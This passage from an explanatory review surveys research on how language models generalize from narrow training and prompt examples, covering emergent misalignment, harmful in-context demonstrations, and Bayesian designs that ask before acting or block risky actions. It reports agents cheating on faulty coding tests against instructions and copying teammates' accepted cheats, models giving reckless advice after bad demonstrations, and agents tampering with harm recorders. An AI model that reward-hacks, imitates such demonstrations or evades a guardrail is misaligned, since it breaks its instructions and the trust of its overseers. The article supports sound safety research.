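In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that an evil character explains emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently. Bad medical advice also caused much less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as code with the same content.

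The correlation is probably stronger than it would be for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to twenty and reported the layer of the network that fitted best. Distance predicted almost nothing when they slightly reworded the same question. But the general pattern is convincing, and *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment spreads more readily when the training and test questions have a similar structure. A bad character that appears most strongly on questions like those in training would fit both accounts.

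Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at how the spread depends on how well the model has learned the trained behaviour. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice there and in other fields. The two rates were related by approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

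where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the trained field does so 31% of the time in the other. If it reaches 90% in the trained field, the other rate rises to 61%.

For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted the results across different models, training times and numbers of examples. Two common ways of restraining training also left the line roughly unchanged, so they limited the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Changing only three layers near the network's output worked better. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, this gave a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only three layers near the input were changed. The choice of layers made no such difference for excessive flattery, which spread almost completely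 either way.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Diluting bad examples with good ones can leave a model misaligned in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to relieve boredom on a *fishing* trip. In Bayesian terms, the good recipes are evidence against an assistant that is harmful everywhere, but not against one that is harmful whenever the topic is related to the sea.

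Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a similar result. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to reply in the form of Python code. The teaching control also produced more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the training requests.

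Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to explain when a behaviour stays in the context where the model learned it. They propose that a language model has a default persona, the usual helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour in every context, and that particular instructions activate local personas on top of it. Fine-tuning the model in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads. If the context is more distant, the change stays mostly local.

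To test this, they trained two small open models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. They did so under fifteen different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated

$$\text{narrowness}=\text{rate under the training prompt}-\text{average rate under other prompts}$$

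In one run, a model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Its narrowness, the difference between those rates, was only 9.6 points. For brief reasoning, narrowness is calculated from a measure of length instead of a rate. Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce greater narrowness, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

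Correlations like these could have another cause, so Zhao and colleagues changed the distance from the default directly. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat under that prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, which means the cheating spread completely. Making the playful mentor resemble other characters also broadened the spread somewhat, so closeness to the default may not be the only cause. The measure can rank contexts but can't predict an exact rate, and Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts.

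The idea also suggests a remedy, penalizing changes to the model's default behaviour during training. In one experiment, a model trained by trial and error on programming problems learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of its gains in accuracy.

### Fast learning by gradient descent

A pretrained network under fine-tuning is both gradient-trained and sample-efficient, so it doesn't fit either side of the usual contrast. The CoinRun agent and GPT-4.1 both learned by gradient descent. One failed to learn its intended goal from 100,000 levels, and the other took on a new identity from 90 facts and 3,000 ordinary examples. The main difference was what each network had learned beforehand. (Examples in a prompt can cause a similar spread without changing the weights at all.)

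That earlier learning also affects which mistakes a network can make. The CoinRun agent had no concept of a villain or a dictator, so it could only learn a crude rule like "run right". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 already had those concepts, and a small dataset was enough to make them act on them. When these models misgeneralized, the unintended rule affected far more of their behavior, though they didn't necessarily misgeneralize more often. Even the code-trained GPT-4o gave no clearly misaligned answer to about 94% of the larger set of questions.

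If faster learners were more prone to emergent misalignment, stronger models should show it more. GPT-4o was more affected than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was unaffected unless the researchers asked it for code. But these models differ in many ways, and other researchers have since produced it in much smaller models. Evans said the relation to a model's strength isn't well understood, though bigger models clearly don't avoid the problem. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than today's best.

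Pretrained networks can be quick to correct as well. After training on insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well. When Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of good conversation instead, the misalignment rate under the coding prompt was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the ordinary test.

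Looking inside the network may reveal misalignment that ordinary tests miss. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for morally dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. They knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misbehaviour, so it is less clear how well this would work for a kind of misalignment nobody has seen before.

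Evans expects good behaviour to spread from narrow training too, but he thinks this would help developers less. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, while developers want a specific kind of good behaviour and need it to be extremely reliable. With a billion users a month, he pointed out, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect a lot of people.

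## Does learning in context generalize more safely than learning in the weights?

People, induced programs and trained networks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of sample efficiency. Language models allow a more controlled test. The same model can receive the same information in its prompt or through fine-tuning, so only the way it learns changes, while its architecture and pretraining stay the same. Learning from the prompt usually takes fewer examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, note that a few examples in a prompt can be enough for a new task, while fine-tuning often needs hundreds or thousands to generalize well.

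Many earlier comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning varied more than the learning method. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that fine-tuned a different, larger model than it prompted, and others that fine-tuned for only one or a few passes through the data. In all of them, the test material might already have been in the models' pretraining data.

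### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues avoided that last problem by using invented facts. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of these facts or put the set in its prompt (an eighth of it, for the largest sets). Then they tested what else the model could conclude from them.

One dataset, from an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues, contains 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of imaginary celebrities. For some celebrities the name always comes first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For others both orders appear, in separate examples. The test gives the model a description of someone from the first group and four names to choose from. Guessing would get 25% right, but the fine-tuned model got almost none right. It always preferred names that had followed a description in training, whichever description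 the test gave. With all the sentences in its prompt, the same model got nearly every name right.

The fine-tuned model had in effect learned that only certain names come after descriptions. This rule fits the training data well, because names from the first group never come after descriptions there. The rule was unintended, and the model followed it so consistently that it did worse than chance.

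| Test | Example | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed descriptions | Name the director of *A Journey Through Time* | Almost none right | Nearly all right |
| Reversed comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon, so glon are less dangerous than femp | Worse | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Deductions | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
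| Categories with one known fact | Infer everything about a kind of animal from the group it belongs to | Poor | Hardly better |

The last test used the most realistic dataset, 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations between the categories were real, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". Prompting did better than fine-tuning overall, most clearly on reversals and deductions.

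Deductions like these matter for safety because developers can't spell out every consequence of a rule. Suppose an agent learns that nobody may delete a will and, from a separate document, that the file "Harper 2" is a will. The agent seems more likely to infer that it may not delete "Harper 2" if both sentences are in its prompt than if it learned them by fine-tuning.

The advantage of learning from the prompt has exceptions. On some tests, including deductions, a smaller version of the model did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the prompted model much less accurate. The fine-tuned model also made some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another way to infer that eagles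 are birds.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains how to interpret such exceptions. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model retains them, any advantage of fine-tuning comes from the model failing to use information in the prompt. Fine-tuning that makes only a small adjustment to the weights can store a limited amount of information, so it may never match the prompt, however much data the developer adds.

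Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to make fine-tuning generalize better. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence and to infer what each document implied when combined with all the others, then added the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as in-context learning, and often better. The added sentences contained no new information, but they stated what the original data only implied. Mistaken inferences would enter the weights in the same way, so the method's safety depends on the reasoning that produces the added sentences.

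These experiments used one family of models from 2024. In most of the tests, the right answer followed logically from the facts, so the tests mainly measured whether a learner draws the conclusions its data support. They are weaker evidence of what a learner does when the data support several conclusions.

### Examples as evidence about the task

In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that a model can learn a new task from its prompt, without being trained on it, because it performs an implicit form of Bayesian inference. To predict the next word of a web page, a model has to infer what kind of page it is, because the same words continue differently in a recipe and in a court judgment. A prompt full of examples resembles a page on which one hidden task produced every line, so a model that is good at identifying pages will tend to identify the task too.

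Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, set out a version of this theory in which the prompt contains an instruction i, N examples and a new question x. The model's answer is a weighted vote over tasks t, as in the number game:

$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\;p(t\mid \text{prompt}),\qquad p(t\mid \text{prompt})\;\propto\; p(t)\,p(i\mid t)\,p(x\mid t)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n,y_n\mid t)$$

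The prior p(t) comes from pretraining, and each example multiplies the weight of a task by how probable that task makes it. If pretraining covered the intended task, the error shrinks roughly as

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon$$

Here α measures how strongly the average example distinguishes the intended task from its closest rival, β covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of examples, and ε measures how far the real model departs from ideal Bayesian inference. If no example separates the two tasks, α is zero and the first term never shrinks.

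Tong and colleagues tested the role of α with small transformers that had to work out whether a series of examples showed addition, subtraction or multiplication. The arithmetic was modulo 17, so numbers start again from 0 after 16. The pair 0 and 0 can't distinguish the three tasks, because 0 + 0, 0 − 0 and 0 × 0 are all 0. When a quarter of the examples distinguished the tasks and the rest were pairs of zeros, the error was 45% after 8 examples and 5% after 64. When every example distinguished them, the error eventually fell to 0.3%.

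Later work keeps the central idea that examples are evidence about a task, but no longer treats the model as an ideal Bayesian. The ε term allows for departures from that ideal. An ideal reasoner would find nonsense names no harder than ordinary ones, but Gemini's accuracy fell sharply when it was given them. Lampinen and colleagues also cite studies in which the inductive biases of in-context learning changed with model size and the variety of pretraining tasks.

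The theory also doesn't cover tasks outside the prior. A task with zero prior weight keeps zero weight after any number of examples, which is a form of misspecification. Tong and colleagues argue that a model can still carry out such a task if someone breaks it into familiar steps, although errors add up across the steps.

### When the examples are ambiguous

Tong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The pairs fit "country to capital" and "country to largest city" equally well, but the first rule gives Washington and the second gives New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out capitals. Tong and colleagues also measured how much the choice of examples matters.

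In their experiment, two openly available Qwen3 models were given countries paired with sports and had to name the sport for a new country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, which point to one rule. Others used sports with some connection to the country that fit several rules. The new countries came from the same list for both kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

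| Examples in the prompt | Smaller model, ambiguous | Smaller model, distinctive | Larger model, ambiguous | Larger model, distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 42 |
| 4 | 15 | 41 | 27 | 54 |
| 8 | 16 | 56 | 20 | 60 |

Going from two ambiguous examples to eight barely helped the smaller model and didn't help the larger one. The log-odds rule predicts this for examples that fit every hypothesis about equally well. However, the experiment drew on only ten examples of each kind. It also counted any other sport as wrong, so it doesn't show which rules the models followed instead.

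Chenglei Si and colleagues studied that question in 2023 with GPT-3 models. They wrote prompts in which two features, such as a text's sentiment and its punctuation, predicted the label equally well, then tested the models on texts where the two features disagreed. The models strongly tended to follow sentiment. Instructions could push them towards another feature but often failed to overcome a strong preference. Unlike the husky classifier's reliance on snow, a bias towards meaning over punctuation usually matches what a person intends, but it makes the models less reliable when someone does want to sort texts by punctuation.

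A preference for simple rules might also settle ambiguous cases. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether language models have this preference. They described small invented worlds to seven models, left out some of the facts, and asked for hypotheses that would explain a list of observations. For example, a world might contain rats and squirrels, both rodents, and the observations might show that various rats and squirrels are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains all the observations. The pair "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" does too, but it is less economical and doesn't cover other rodents, such as beavers.

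With one missing fact and a very simple world, every model found the intended hypothesis more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts and slightly more complicated worlds, most models dropped below 50%. They often explained all the observations without finding the simplest explanation, and sometimes they repeated the observations as hypotheses. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did better than the older models, but they also found an adequate explanation more often than the simplest one. Eight worked examples of similar difficulty improved the results on the more complicated worlds.

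### Right answers from unintended rules

Scores can't show how often a model gets the right answer from the wrong rule. To find out, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rules, then judged every rule by hand. Their study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 test grids in the ARC format. Each puzzle involves one of sixteen simple ideas, such as "inside and outside".

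In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and both people and Claude described it that way. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong test grid. O3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest, and Gemini's was very similar. Both rules gave the right answer by luck. The next table covers only correct grids, which the models produced from text using Python tools.

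| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit them | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini were therefore based on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Leaving out the rules that nobody could classify raises the figure for people to 8.9%.

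More than half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted every example. Across the three models, the published percentages work out to about 312 such rules, of which 158 gave the right grid and 154 the wrong one. A test that checked only the grid would have missed about half of these unintended rules.

Thinking for longer didn't solve the problem. When o3 worked without tools at medium instead of low effort, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.1%. But the share of grids for which it stated the intended rule hardly changed, going from about 54% to 55%. Rules that failed on the examples became rarer, falling from 25% to 17%, while unintended rules that fitted the examples rose from 21% to 28%. The extra effort made o3 better at finding a rule that fits, but hardly better at finding the one the puzzle's author meant. (These shares combine the published figures for right and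 wrong grids, and each setting had only one full run.)

The comparison with people has several weaknesses. People saw coloured pictures, whereas the models saw grids of digits, and many of the unintended rules used the digits. People might have found the same shortcuts if they had seen digits. The researchers also had no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so we don't know how often people adopted an unintended rule that failed. Two judges agreed on how to classify a rule only about 85% of the time.

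All three models date from 2025, and newer ones solve far harder puzzles, but the researchers found signs of the same tendency in GPT-5.2. Replacing the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, which doesn't change the rule, lowered its accuracy from about 79% to 65% on the first edition of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second.

When the models were given pictures, the gap between answers and rules reversed. Gemini gave the right grid only 5.8% of the time but stated the intended rule 23.5% of the time. It often identified the rule but misread the size of the grid or the position of an object. Accuracy can therefore also understate how well a learner finds intended concepts.

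### Ten tests of the same rule

Testing a learner on more cases of a rule is another way to tell whether it has found the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles around the same sixteen ideas. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, and the researchers checked by hand that the examples determine the rule.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight pretrained models tested, solved 63% of the test grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably had the whole rule for a fair number of them. In many others, it may have had a partial rule that worked on some grids. Errors in copying large grids must also account for some of the failures. Because the models didn't have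 to explain their answers, these figures can't show which failures came from partial rules and which from copying errors.

The same study includes a rare comparison with a network trained from scratch by gradient descent. This network had only 18 million parameters. Trained on the three examples from every puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so for 58%, far more often than Qwen3.5 did from three examples in its prompt. The less efficient learner therefore learned more reliable rules when given eight times the data, but the pretrained models never received the extra examples, so the comparison is uneven.

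Mondorf and colleagues then looked for shared abstractions inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples. For sets of two puzzles that share a property and a third that doesn't, they measured how often the matching pair produced more similar activity, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

In the middle layers of Qwen3.5, the figure was 73% for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, but only 65% for puzzles that share one of the sixteen ideas. The grouping by operation stayed almost as strong when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the grids' appearance doesn't fully explain it.

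These models therefore form stable abstractions across very different puzzles, but they organize puzzles more by what to do than by ideas such as "inside and outside". When examples are ambiguous, a learner that represents the operation more clearly than the reason for choosing an object might recolour the wrong object. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Mondorf and colleagues didn't test whether altering the internal activity changed the answers, and so didn't show that the models rely on it.

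### Bad examples in a prompt

Models can also generalize flexibly from harmful examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow domain can make it misbehave in general, and Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that putting bad examples in a prompt can do the same without changing the weights. They attribute this to a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. Instructing the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

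In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harmful text itself is responsible or the way the prompt presents it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a prompt containing eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. The advice appeared either as the assistant's own answers to earlier questions or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects.

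Presenting the advice as the assistant's answers raised the model's rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. When the same words were presented as documents, the model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The difference was nearly as large when the researchers dropped every question about money, physical risk, medicine or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model with the bad demonstrations advised cutting off all social support so that the person would have to cope alone.

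Bayesian inference gives a natural explanation. A helpful assistant may well consult documents that contain bad advice, so their presence in the prompt is little evidence about what kind of assistant the model should play. But a record of the assistant's own reckless answers is much more probable if the assistant is reckless. The same reasoning explains why fine-tuning on insecure code did less damage when a teacher had asked for the code.

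Other tests by Liu and colleagues fit this account. Labelling the questions and answers as examples of what not to do kept misalignment at zero. Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised misalignment from 0% to 68%, but the same request had no effect when the documents contained good advice. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain part of this, since a model that follows instructions will imitate bad advice when asked to.

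The effect also depends heavily on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, although these models are also good at learning from a prompt. So the ability to learn from a few examples doesn't by itself make a model copy bad ones. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples of financial advice, and the model refused more often when given more.

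When the researchers told Gemini in its system prompt to treat a block of text as untrusted evidence, attacks that had caused misalignment in 40% to 56% of answers caused none in 105 answers per condition. The model could still use facts that appeared only in that block. Nobody had designed the attacks to get around this instruction, so an attacker who tried to might do better.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

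Prompts increasingly contain text by other AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) studies what agents learn from one another, using 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In the basic task, an agent writes a program, but one of the tests that check it is faulty. The agent can be honest, by submitting correct code that fails the test or by reporting the fault, or it can cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbid.

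When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round 33% cheated, even though the file was still empty, so they can't have been copying anyone. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. They had two conflicting indications of what their supervisors wanted, a stated rule and a stated reward, and many followed the reward.

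Examples from teammates had a far greater effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An accepted cheat is evidence about which rules the supervisors enforce, so a good Bayesian learner would take it into account. But Vaid found that marking the teammate's cheat as rejected did little to reduce cheating. That is hard to explain if the agents were inferring what succeeds, and suggests that many simply copied their teammates.

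The habit also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents had generalized from a few examples, as efficient learners do, but nobody had chosen those examples to teach them. Anyone who knew the stated rule could have recognized each example as a violation.

### How long a lesson lasts

What a model learns from a prompt normally lasts only for that conversation, whereas a change to the weights affects every later conversation. If bad examples in a prompt make 30% of a model's answers harmful, but only one conversation in a thousand contains them, then 0.03% of all answers are harmful. If fine-tuning on the same examples makes only 6% of answers harmful, but does so in every conversation, there are 200 times as many harmful answers overall.

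A prompt is also easier to repair. Deleting the bad examples from it restores the model's original behavior exactly. Correcting a fine-tuned model takes more training, which still left some misalignment in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. But a good correction in a prompt is lost just as easily. An agent whose user teaches it today that wills matter may delete a will tomorrow unless the system saves the correction.

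Saving lessons removes much of the difference between learning in context and learning in the weights. The shared file in Vaid's experiments kept each cheat available to every teammate in the next round. If half of all conversations drew on such a file, the 30% effect in the example above would make 15% of answers harmful, a higher rate than the fine-tuned model's. Someone could still read the file and delete the cheats, which isn't possible with weights, but they would have to find every copy and notice which lessons were bad.

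In-context learning is therefore probably the safer choice when a developer selects the examples, marks outside text as evidence and clears the context between tasks. These experiments are much less reassuring about agents that write their own notes and read one another's. If a developer also fine-tuned the next model on records of such agents' work, as Lampinen and colleagues did with a model's inferences, a cheat that began as one example in one agent's prompt could become part of that model's weights.

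## Does the learner notice that its examples are ambiguous?

A learner that favours the wrong rule can still avoid harm if it recognizes that another rule also fits its examples and checks before acting. This is the main safety advantage that researchers claim for Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner gives some probability to every hypothesis its examples haven't ruled out, so it can find cases where the leading hypotheses make different predictions, and hold back or ask.

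Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a file and assigns probability p = 0.9 to the rule that allows it. Deleting the file gains 1 if that rule is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Asking the owner loses 0.5 because it takes up her time, and she always answers correctly.

| Option | Average value | If p = 0.9 | If p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | p − 20(1 − p) | −1.1 | 0.979 |
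| Ask, then delete only if the owner agrees | p − 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.499 |
| Leave the file alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should ask before deleting a file unless p, the probability that its rule is right, exceeds 0.975, so at 0.9 it should ask. But if it wrongly gives the rule a probability of 0.999, it deletes the file without asking. If such rules are right nine times in ten, it loses an average of 1.1 per file, whereas asking would have gained 0.4. Having several hypotheses therefore helps only if the learner's probabilities are roughly accurate.

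A strong prior can make them very inaccurate. In the earlier example of the file-deleting agent, the prior favored "unopened for a year" over the intended concept by about a million to one, and ordinary examples didn't change those odds. The agent still has the intended concept among its hypotheses, but under these assumptions it would ask about the will only if a wrong deletion were more than about 524,000 times as bad as a right one is good.

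### Instructions as evidence

Designers often tell a machine what they want by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the machine treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as a definition of it. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives straight in. Their method would have the robot do the following:

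1. It considers many reward functions that Alice might have had in mind, including some that penalize lava.
2. For each candidate, it works out how well the behaviour that Alice's written function produces would score in the environment she designed it for.
3. It gives more weight to the candidates under which that behaviour scores well compared with the behaviour other written functions would have produced.
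4. In a new environment, it picks the route that does best under the worst of the candidates it still considers plausible.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, with the likelihood

$$P(\tilde r\mid r)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,V_r(\tilde r)\big)$$

where r̃ is the written function, r is a candidate for the true one, and V is the average score under r of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the original environment. The number β expresses how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. There was no lava in the environment she had in mind, so candidates that penalize lava, ignore it or reward it explain her choice equally well.

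The fourth step makes the robot cautious. Suppose three equally likely candidates give −10, 0 and +10 for crossing the lava, and the shortcut saves time worth 2 points. The lava values average to zero, so a robot that maximizes its average reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the shortcut could score −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average ignores the uncertainty the robot worked to obtain.

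In tests on small grid maps, robots using this method largely avoided lava, even when they had no lava sensor and only fifty raw measurements of each cell. They did worse when the written reward function depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, so lava received one of those labels. The method also requires the candidate reward functions to include a good approximation of the true one. A robot that senses terrain only as colour values, and considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of those values, may have no such candidate.

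Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system ask its designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions that would reveal most about the true reward function. Their method performed substantially better in new environments than the original.

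### Acting where the leading hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to imitate a person and returns control to her when it is unsure. At each moment it does the following:

1. It weights many models of how the person acts, using Bayes' rule and only the actions she chose herself.
2. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
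3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the person to choose with whatever probability remains.

Suppose a person would either delete a file or keep it, and three leading models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 that she would delete it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the three models gives it, which is 0.1 for deleting and 0.1 for keeping, so it asks the remaining 80% of the time. If all three models gave deletion 0.9, it would never ask.

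The true model of the person stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. While it does, the agent is never more likely to take a given action without asking than the person would be to take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge, and that the agent's probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time. Unlike earlier theorems about imitation, these results don't require a world that restarts after a mistake.

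They illustrate the method with an agent that imitates a travel agency employee choosing restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The agent considers 531,441 models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked the employee roughly 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in only about 12,300 steps per run, so the agent asked on about 4% of the decisions.

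The theorems give a much stronger guarantee of safety than of how rarely the learner will ask. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in the example, and equal prior weights, the probability that the true model ever drops out is at most about five in a billion. But the bound on asking guarantees only that the cubes of the asking probabilities add up to no more than about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The evidence that the amount of asking can stay manageable therefore comes from the toy example.

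The guarantees also assume that the true model is in the set, though Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model is likely to match a real person exactly. They also require α to be well below the true model's prior weight, which designers usually don't know. In the file example, where the intended concept starts a million to one behind, an agent with α at 1% would exclude that concept from its leading set and delete the will without asking. The strongest results also require the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

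### Guarding against the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the same idea to supervise other AI systems. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, they describe a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the risk.

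In their theorem, the committee consists of the leading theories, selected with the same α rule:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{action},\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{leading theories}}P(\text{harm}\mid \text{action},\tau)$$

Here τ* is the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds at all times, provided α is less than δ times the prior weight of τ*. If that weight is one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million.

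Suppose three theories have weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict harm from an action with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 60%. The weighted average is 3.3%, so a guardrail with a 5% risk limit would allow the action if it used the average, but block it if it used the highest of the three probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game in which an agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns, and too large a reward sets off an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

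Risk also accumulates over time when only the risk of each single action is limited. Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The approach has a clearer advantage when no amount of ordinary data can distinguish between theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recorder works, the two agree on every observation, so the data never change their relative weights. A guardrail that keeps both among its leading theories could block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the recorder, if the true theory counts tampering as harm. A learner that had settled on the second theory would not identify the tampering as harmful.

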